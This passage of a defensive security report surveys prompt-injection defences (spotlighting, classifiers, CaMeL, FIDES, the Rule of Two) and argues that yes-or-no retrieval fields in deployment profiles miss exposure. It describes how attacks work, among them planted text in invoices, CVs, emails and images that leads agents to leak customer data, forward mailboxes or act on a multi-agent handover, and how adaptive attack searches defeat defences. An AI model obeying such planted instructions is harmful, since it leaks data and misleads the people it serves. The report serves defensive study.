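Spotlighting marks or encodes retrieved text so that the model can more easily recognise it as data. Prompt sandwiching, a related method, repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Both add little overhead. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks, with attacks present. The model completed 61% of the users' tasks without a defence, 66% with spotlighting and 70% with prompt sandwiching. With a classifier that looked for injections, it completed only 32%.

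Developers can also train a model to prioritize the operator's and user's instructions over anything in a document. Anthropic does this by placing injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding the model for refusing to follow them.

Most of these defences do well against a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences, two of them mainly for jailbreaks, against attackers who adapted. In the automated attacks, a program proposed planted texts, scored how close each came to success and used the best ones to write the next round. More than 500 people also took part in a competition to break the defences. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on seven defences against prompt injection.

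| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Makes clear which text is data | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers that flag planted instructions | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | A classifier of the same kind | 71% |

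Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against SecAlign. The tests differed between defences, so the rates don't show which defence is best. The search had a large computing budget and could try again after each failure. When attacking the classifiers, it also received their confidence scores, which a commercial product may not reveal to outsiders. But an attacker who practises on a copy of the system has many of the same advantages.

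Nasr and colleagues still recommend classifiers as one part of a defence, because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. That is useful on the open web, where scans have found mostly crude injections. The researchers are more doubtful about training on a fixed collection of attacks. In image recognition, training on attacks gave meaningful protection only when developers generated new ones against the model as it learned. OpenAI's use of GPT-Red to train GPT-6 Astra is closer to that method.

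*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows that old test cases can be misleading even without an adaptive attacker. None of the attacks selected from an existing set worked on a recent model, with or without a defence. Of the newly written attacks, 17.5% worked without a defence, and the same share worked against SecAlign. PromptArmor (a defence that shares its name with a security company) and a classifier based on the DeBERTa language model both reduced the rate to 7.5%, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and only 40% with the classifier. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that only about 40 cases were tested, so small differences mean little.

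Classifiers can improve without a change of model. Anthropic tested its Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker that combined techniques the company already knew to be effective and had 100 attempts per environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Because the attacker built on known techniques, the test was probably easier to pass than one with new attacks. Anthropic considers a rate of about 1% a meaningful risk.

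### After the model

Even if the model follows a planted instruction, the surrounding software may prevent harm by blocking the resulting action. One way is to ask the user for approval before any consequential action, such as sending money. Costa and colleagues warn that users tire of these requests and that attackers can persuade users to agree. The software should therefore ask only about serious actions. It should also show the recipient and amount directly from the pending action, because a misled model may describe the action as harmless.

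Blocking outside images and links in the assistant's answers prevents data from leaving the way it did in EchoLeak. Copilot already blocked some of them, but not enough to stop the attack. A stricter product would load no outside images and show web addresses as plain text, though this would make its answers less convenient to check. Blocking images and links wouldn't have stopped ShadowLeak, which sent data out through the agent's own browsing tool, so the operator also has to restrict outgoing requests from tools.

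An operator can also give the model fewer tools. One defence, Tool Filter, has the model choose the tools it needs for a task before it reads any outside content, and removes the rest. In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, this reduced successful attacks from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks could misuse a tool that the task required, such as the email-sending tool an assistant needs when a user asks it to reply to an email.

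The "lethal trifecta" that the software developer Simon Willison saw in EchoLeak can also help an operator decide which ability to remove. As he explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Suppose an assistant can read an employee's mail and salary records but has no way to send data out, because it cannot load images, open web addresses or send messages. A planted email might make it collect the salaries, but it could only show them to the employee, who is already allowed to see them.

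Removing a tool's ability to send data out does not prevent other kinds of harm. A hidden line in a CV can still get an unsuitable applicant shortlisted by the recruiter's CV-scoring tool, and planted false information can still make a staff assistant give the wrong expenses limit.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison (2025) covered in his series *Prompt injection*, is broader. It allows an agent at most two of these abilities in one session:

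- processing untrusted input
- access to private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating externally

An agent that needs all three abilities must have supervision, for example from a person who approves its actions. The third ability includes making changes, so the rule also covers harms such as deleted files. However, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the mailbox and sends replies has all three abilities, so the rule would require supervision for one of the main products that vendors want to automate.

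An agent that follows the rule can still do damage. An agent that reads public web pages and posts to a company's social media account has only two of the abilities, but text planted on one of those pages could make it publish something defamatory.

### One email through CaMeL

Some researchers have tried to let an agent keep all three abilities while restricting what untrusted text can influence. The best-known design is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

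1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds the address and sends the reminder.
2. Software called an interpreter runs the program and fetches the email, but does not show it to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), such labels record both a value's source and who may read it.
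5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a security policy. If the policy allows only trusted recipients and the address is unknown, it asks the user.

Suppose the email contains planted text telling AI systems to forward the whole mailbox. The program has no step that forwards anything, and the text can't add one because the planning model never receives it. The text might instead make the second model return the attacker's address as Bob's. Willison's earlier two-model design had no defence against this. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an email, so the interpreter won't send the reminder without asking the user. But it would also ask if the address really were Bob's and the user had never written to him before.

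Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defence that doesn't rely on more AI to detect attacks. He also worries that users will have to write security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades in the field. CaMeL's designers don't claim to have solved prompt injection completely.

### FIDES and the tasks it loses

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system based on the same principle. It labels the results of each tool call and hides untrusted parts from the planning model. It blocks an action if the labels break a policy. For example, a policy might let the agent send a message only if every recipient is allowed to read the information in it.

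FIDES can also release a very small amount of untrusted information to the planner. If a user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested by email, an isolated model can read the messages and return only "yes" or "no". Planted text could make that answer wrong, but it can't pass an instruction to the planner through a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and time, and FIDES passes them to the calendar tool without showing them to the planner.

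The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without protection, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES and its policies, AgentDojo counted three successes, but the researchers checked these by hand and found no real violations. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed with no attack present. The middle column shows a simpler system that applies the same kind of policies but doesn't hide anything from the planner, so reading one untrusted email can block later actions.

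| Tasks | No protection | Policies only | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

AgentDojo has 97 such tasks, so the agent completed about 79 of them without protection and 50 with FIDES. FIDES blocked some tasks by design. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which a defence against planted instructions should prevent. In other cases, GPT-4o confused the names that stood in for hidden text or read untrusted content it didn't need. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, the completion rate for travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

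The choice of policy also affects how many tasks an agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested an agent on office, travel and Slack tasks under a version of the FIDES policy and under one based more closely on where data came from. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under the first and 62.5% under the second, compared with 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

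### CaMeL on newer models

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on systems in which a main agent delegates work to several others. The tests covered five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Claude Fable 5, with 949 attacks on each. Using CaMeL for every agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. On a separate set of 112 ordinary tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models and 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

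CaMeL improved security mainly for older models. The rate of successful attacks fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1, but only from 1.5% to zero for Fable 5, and GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL. On these figures, a company using a current model would give up many tasks to stop very few attacks, but the attacks came from a public benchmark, and newer ones may succeed. CaMeL's main advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

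The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One of the database records contained planted text. The main agent included the summary in its request to a second agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as the user's instructions. The second agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data to the second agent separately. After that, no attack succeeded, but task completion fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

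In that evaluation, CaMeL ran without any security policies, so the fixed program was its only defense. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that a fixed program isn't always enough. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. The two results without policies probably differ because the attacks were different. A fixed program stops an attacker who needs an extra step, such as sending a second email, but only a policy stops one who needs to change a value, such as the recipient of an email the user requested.

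*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes two attacks that got around the fixed program. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file listed. Labels cannot separate a file author's legitimate instructions from malicious ones if the user has asked the agent to obey that author.

Designs of this kind also leave the content of an answer largely unprotected. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of three emails to be sent on Slack. One email could contain an instruction to make the summary empty. The right person would still receive the message and no data would leak, but the message would be useless. A stricter policy could prevent this by blocking any message that depends on untrusted text, but then the user could never send a summary of an email from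 outside.

*The Devil is in the Context* compares CaMeL with PromptArmor. CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate in the test, at 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. With PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and 90% of tasks were completed. An operator might accept CaMeL's low completion rate for an assistant that pays invoices, or decide not to automate the payments at all.

### The NCSC's advice

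David C's first recommendation for the NCSC is that developers should know prompt injection exists, and that the managers responsible for a system should know no product will remove the risk completely. He advises buyers to be wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

He writes that the most important step in designing a system is to understand that the model is inherently confusable. Designers should therefore focus more on limiting what the system can do with ordinary software, and not just on keeping malicious text away from the model. He recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who emails a company can't search its customer database, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. If followed strictly, the rule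 would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent an assistant from looking up a customer's order while answering the customer's email, unless the software gave it access to that order alone.

David C also refers developers to the CaMeL paper and a later paper on design patterns. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes the later paper's main trade-off, that an agent becomes safer by losing the ability to attempt arbitrary tasks.

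David C suggests marking external text as data to make attacks harder. He also recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably need several attempts, so failed tool calls may give early warning. This works less well against someone who has perfected an attack on their own copy of the product, because the first attempt the company sees may succeed. The logs can still help investigators find the planted text and work out what the assistant did after reading it.

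Even with all these measures, the remaining security risk is too high for some systems. David C advises that such systems may not be a good use for a language model.

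## What a yes-or-no retrieval field in a deployment profile gets wrong

A company with dozens of AI systems usually relies on deployment profiles to decide which of these measures each system needs. Someone fills in a profile, which is a written description of the system, and the company uses the answers to choose which risks to assess, which tests to run and which controls to apply. The profile might cover the model, the hosting, any personal data and the actions the system can take. It may also include a retrieval flag, a yes-or-no field for whether the system uses retrieval.

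A "no" in the retrieval field can exclude indirect prompt injection from all later security work. Suppose a security team runs its planted-document tests and scans incoming files only for systems marked "yes". A system marked "no" still gets the tests for direct prompt injection and may pass them. Its record then shows a passed security test and nothing about planted text, without anyone having had to consider that risk or decide whether to accept it.

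A wrong answer about retrieval can also lead a team to overlook relevant security guidance. NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for computer systems of all kinds. NIST says organisations can select controls from it, modify them for unique risks and add guidance for a particular application. A ready-made selection for one kind of situation is called an overlay, and an organisation that misjudges its situation will pick the wrong one. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* offers a prioritised list of controls for RAG, including input validation and real-time monitoring. A team that believes its assistant has no retrieval has little reason to consult that list, even if the assistant routinely reads email from strangers.

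### What the published frameworks ask

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, includes prompt injection in its Top 10 for LLM applications. The Top 10 is a list of risks, so it has no retrieval field. OWASP recommends it for quick awareness and describes it as intentionally incomplete.

Other guidance comes closer to a deployment profile. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* includes a decision tree for identifying which threats apply to a system. Google's *Risk Self Assessment* and *Agent Risk Self Assessment* are questionnaires based on the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). ETSI, a European standards body, published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025 and reissued it as a European standard that December. NIST (2026) has outlined the first of a planned series of overlays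 for AI systems, covering predictive AI such as software that forecasts when a machine will fail.

| Framework | Retrieval | Untrusted content |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Exchange | Asks whether the system adds data to the model's input, for example through RAG or memory | Asks separately about "untrusted data in a prompt" |
| Google, general questionnaire | No separate question | No separate question |
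| Google, agent questionnaire | No question | Names "untrusted content" as a cause of harm, but doesn't ask what the agent reads |
| ETSI | No question | Requires a risk assessment of the system's permissions on "other systems or data sources" |
| NIST, outline for predictive AI | No question | Separates "proprietary data" from "public-facing input data" |

OWASP's decision tree largely avoids this fault because its question about injection doesn't depend on its question about RAG. OWASP tells anyone using a generative model to consider indirect prompt injection if the system puts untrusted data in a prompt, and gives a retrieved CV as an example. Someone who thinks only a vector database counts as retrieval would still reach that question. For RAG systems, OWASP AI Exchange also asks whether "anyone other than trusted engineers" can influence the corpus, for example through shared drives,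 tickets or uploads. This is the second of the five premises, that outsiders can write to what the system reads.

Google's general questionnaire has 13 questions, many of them about training data and access to models. It links prompt injection to only two of them, which ask whether the company does adversarial testing and training and whether it builds or deploys agents or tools that take actions. A company whose assistant only summarises strangers' PDFs could truthfully answer that it does the testing and has no such agents, but the assistant could still follow instructions in one of the PDFs. Google presents the questionnaire as a way to start conversations, so the company probably doesn't expect anyone to rely on the answers alone.

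The agent version includes a question about whether the company has tested its agent against prompt injection. That question still appears if the answer about retrieval is wrong, but a tester who doesn't know what the agent reads might only type attacks into the chat. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Google asks what types of input an agent processes and whether it can distinguish the user's input from "potentially untrusted contextual inputs". Adding that question would make the questionnaire much better at identifying exposure to indirect injection.

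The ETSI standard applies to every AI system in its scope, and its introduction names indirect prompt injection. But its example attacks for threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (the last two extract information about training data). ETSI defines data poisoning as putting malicious data into training datasets, which excludes text planted in a retrieval corpus. A company that treated these examples as a complete checklist could miss planted text even if it never used a retrieval flag.

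NIST's outline separates a maintenance system that runs on a company's own data from a recruitment system that scans applicants' CVs. This is better than a retrieval flag because it concerns where the input comes from. It would work less well for a helpdesk, where the company owns the database but strangers write most of the tickets. NIST plans separate overlays for generative AI and for agents, and NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, so far offers a draft outline only for predictive AI. (NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.)

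None of these frameworks contains a bare yes-or-no retrieval field, but a company could easily create one by shortening such guidance to fit a form. Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, a security company's introduction to the project, lists "RAG usage", but not untrusted data, among the factors in the project's decision tree. These were only examples, but a company that copied them into its profile would have a yes-or-no retrieval field. An earlier version of the OWASP AI Exchange itself began one of its branches with "If you use RAG".

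### A support assistant with "no" in the field

Suppose a company that sells heat pumps has an assistant in its helpdesk software. When an employee opens a customer's ticket, the assistant drafts a reply for the employee to check and send. It can look up any customer's order. In January, the product manager answered "no" to retrieval in the deployment profile. By October, the assistant reads the ticket, the customer's attachments, a summary of that customer's earlier tickets, and web pages it finds by searching.

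Someone posing as a customer could attach an invoice with hidden instructions to look up another person's order and put the delivery address in the draft reply. An employee with 60 tickets to answer that day might send the draft without noticing. The company would then have emailed the address to the attacker.

Tests chosen because the profile says "no" would miss this attack. Only employees use the assistant, so the company's tests for direct injection would cover what staff could make it do, but not what a stranger could make it do by writing a ticket.

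The manager answered "no" carefully. She took retrieval to mean a vector database, which the assistant doesn't have, so her answer was correct in that narrow sense. But the lack of a vector database makes the attack easier, because the attacker's text doesn't have to outrank other documents to reach the model.

She also thought of the assistant as internal, since only staff can use it and it reads from the company's own helpdesk. But a helpdesk the company trusts can still contain text from people it shouldn't trust. *AI Insights*, guidance that the British government updated in March 2026, likewise warns that internal systems with no public chatbot are also vulnerable if they communicate with generative AI "for almost any reason".

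Some of the profile was true in January but is now false. The assistant had no web search until June, when the supplier turned it on for all customers, much as OpenAI and others have added features to existing accounts. The profile had no review date, so nobody looked at it again. ETSI requires developers and operators to reconsider security risks whenever someone adds or updates a setting. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, a change to a retrieval source or tool can invalidate earlier test results.

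Even a yearly review might not have corrected the answer, because the manager didn't know that the supplier had added web search. The supplier had announced it in release notes, which went to the helpdesk administrator. The manager could have asked the supplier for a history of such changes. ETSI recommends that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration, but lets them decide whether to share it with customers. For products with several suppliers, OWASP advises recording responsibilities for each component "rather than assigning one label to the whole product".

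The attachments didn't worry her either, because most are photographs of error codes on a heat pump's display and she thought of planted text as something in a document. *AI Insights* describes attackers who embed instructions in images attached to emails, hoping that the software handling images has weaker defences. If the assistant didn't need photographs, the company could turn off image input. ETSI's standard requires developers to manage the risk from such unused functions. Here the photographs are useful, so the company has to test image input.

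If the manager had known all this and answered "yes", the security team would have run its tests with planted documents, but it could not have learned from the field where to plant them. A "yes" establishes only that the system reads outside content. It doesn't show who can write to that content, how the text reaches the model or what the model can do next, so all systems with a "yes" look equally risky.

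### When "yes" is misleading

The same company has another assistant that helps its engineers install heat pumps. It searches a vector database of 40 pages written by two of the company's technical writers, and only those writers can change the pages. The assistant has no web search or other tools, accepts no files, and shows its answers only to the engineer who asked. It uses retrieval in the textbook sense, so the correct answer in the retrieval field is "yes".

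The security team would then spend days testing for planted text that no outsider could plant, time it could have spent on the support assistant. It might also add a classifier that sometimes blocks a harmless question. The OWASP AI Exchange mentions "many cases of protections in place for threats that effectively don't matter", though this is an observation from experience, without a count.

A "yes" is still useful for other risks. OWASP notes that a vector database rarely enforces the same access rules as the documents' original store, so an engineer might get an answer from a page he isn't allowed to open. Deleting a page from the original store also doesn't automatically delete its passages and embeddings. A company should check both access and deletion, even if its own staff wrote all the documents. But a single field has to cover both how documents are handled and whether outsiders'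 text is present, and these can have different answers.

The low risk of injection also depends on the writers writing every page themselves. If one of them pasted in a chapter from a component maker's manual, the corpus would contain outside text. A component maker is less likely to attack than an anonymous customer, but the company should know that the chapter is there.

### One row for each content path

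A fuller record has one row for each path by which content reaches the model. It has columns for who can add or change the content, how it enters the context, who can switch the path on, whether the content persists into later conversations, and what the model can do after reading it. The last column gives the date someone checked the row against the system's configuration or logs. The support assistant's record might look like this in October 2026:

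| Content | Who can write to it | How it enters the context | Who can switch it on | Persists? | What the model can then do | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket text | Anyone with the support address | Whole, when an employee opens the ticket | Always on | Yes, through the summary | Look up any order, draft a reply, search the web | 14 September, logs |
| Attachments | Anyone with the support address | Whole, with PDFs as extracted text and photographs as images | Helpdesk administrator | Yes, through the summary | As above | 14 September, logs |
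| Summary of earlier tickets | The assistant, working from what customers sent | Added to each new ticket from the same customer | Helpdesk administrator | Yes, with no end date | As above | 14 September, configuration |
| Order records | Staff, and customers in the delivery notes | When the model looks up an order | The company's developers | Yes, in the order database | As above | 14 September, configuration |
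| Web pages | Anyone who can publish a page | When the model decides to search | The supplier by default; the administrator can switch it off | No | As above | Never |

The security team can plan its tests from these rows. It should plant text in a PDF and in a photograph, because the software converts them differently. To test the summary, it needs to plant text in one ticket and check whether the assistant acts on it when a second ticket arrives from the same customer. As in Leong's experiments with saved rules, a test that stopped after one conversation could miss a stored instruction.

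The column for what the model can do has the same entry in every row because all the content ends up in one context. That suggests a simple fix, which is for the developers to limit order lookups to the customer whose ticket is open, using ordinary software that the model can't override. The hidden text in the invoice could no longer make the assistant fetch a stranger's address from the order database. It could still make the assistant draft a false promise of a refund, so the employee would still have to read the reply.

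The "Never" beside web pages is also useful because it shows that nobody at the company has examined a feature the supplier turned on. The administrator may find that employees rarely need web search and switch it off, which would remove the row and close off one way to send data out, in a search query.

The company can fill in part of the record from logs. For an agent's saved memory, the OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* recommends recording the source of each entry, the agent or session that wrote it, and the time. An investigator who finds a suspicious line in a customer's summary can then trace it to the ticket it came from. For a high-risk system, the company might want further columns, such as one for what a RAG system does when retrieval or a permission check fails. OWASP asks about this because an attacker may cause the failure deliberately if the system then answers without its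 usual protections.

The installation assistant needs only one row, for the 40 pages. Two employees can edit them, and the model can do nothing except answer an engineer. Anyone who reads that row can see that the tests for planted text can wait.

### Is a simple flag good enough for triage?

A security team with hundreds of systems can't examine all of them at once. A single yes-or-no field is a reasonable way to choose quickly where to start, but only if few systems marked "no" read text written by outsiders.

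Two hypothetical companies each have 60 AI systems. Each company marks the ten systems that have a vector database "yes" and the other 50 "no". At the first company, nine systems read text that outsiders can write, and eight of those have a vector database. Only one of the 50 systems marked "no" is exposed, so the field sorts the systems well. At the second company, 48 systems read outsiders' text, but only eight of those have a vector database, so 40 of the 50 systems marked "no" are exposed. A team that started with the "yes" group would leave most of the exposed systems until last.

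The second company looks more typical today, because office assistants read mail, uploaded files and web pages even when the operator has no vector database of its own. But the numbers are invented, and the case against the flag is based on product defaults and individual cases, not on a measured rate of wrong answers. An auditor could measure that rate by comparing a sample of profiles with each system's settings and a week of its logs.

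A company that wants a single field for triage would do better to ask whether anyone other than the user and the operator can put content into the model's input. If the person filling in the form doesn't know, the answer should count as "yes". This question is as quick to answer as the retrieval flag, and it classes the support assistant as exposed and the installation assistant as not exposed. Many systems will get a "yes", so the company also needs to ask what the model can do. It can start with the systems that can send data out or change something.

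Some teams triage in much the same way by checking whether a system has all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta". *Five OWASP AI lists one practitioner problem* (2026), a blog post that recommends this test, tells teams whose system passes that "you’re probably fine for now". It also warns that a system with private data and untrusted content can still be vulnerable without external communications. A hurried reviewer could easily misapply the test to the support assistant. It can't send email, so the reviewer might decide that it has no way to send data out, even though an employee sends its drafts to whoever wrote the ticket.

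### Keeping the record up to date

Detailed inventories go out of date, and the staff who maintain them often have more urgent work. An outdated inventory could even be worse than a yes-or-no field, because a full table looks more reliable than a single word. Suppliers make inventories harder to maintain by changing settings several times a year, and customers may not have access to logs of what the model read.

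But a flag goes out of date just as quickly. The support assistant's "no" was misleading from the start, and adding web search in June gave nobody a reason to revise it. Each row in the fuller record has its own date, so a reviewer can check the oldest rows first. A supplier's release notes, a new connector or a change of model can also trigger a check. *AI Insights* recommends reconfirming safeguards after new versions of models and software, and the team could check the affected rows at the same time.

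The amount of detail should depend on what the system can do. The single triage question is enough for an assistant that suggests names for meeting rooms. The support assistant needs a fuller record because it can open every customer's order, but that record has only five rows. An administrator might need an afternoon every few months to check them against the settings and a sample of logs, if the supplier lets customers see both.
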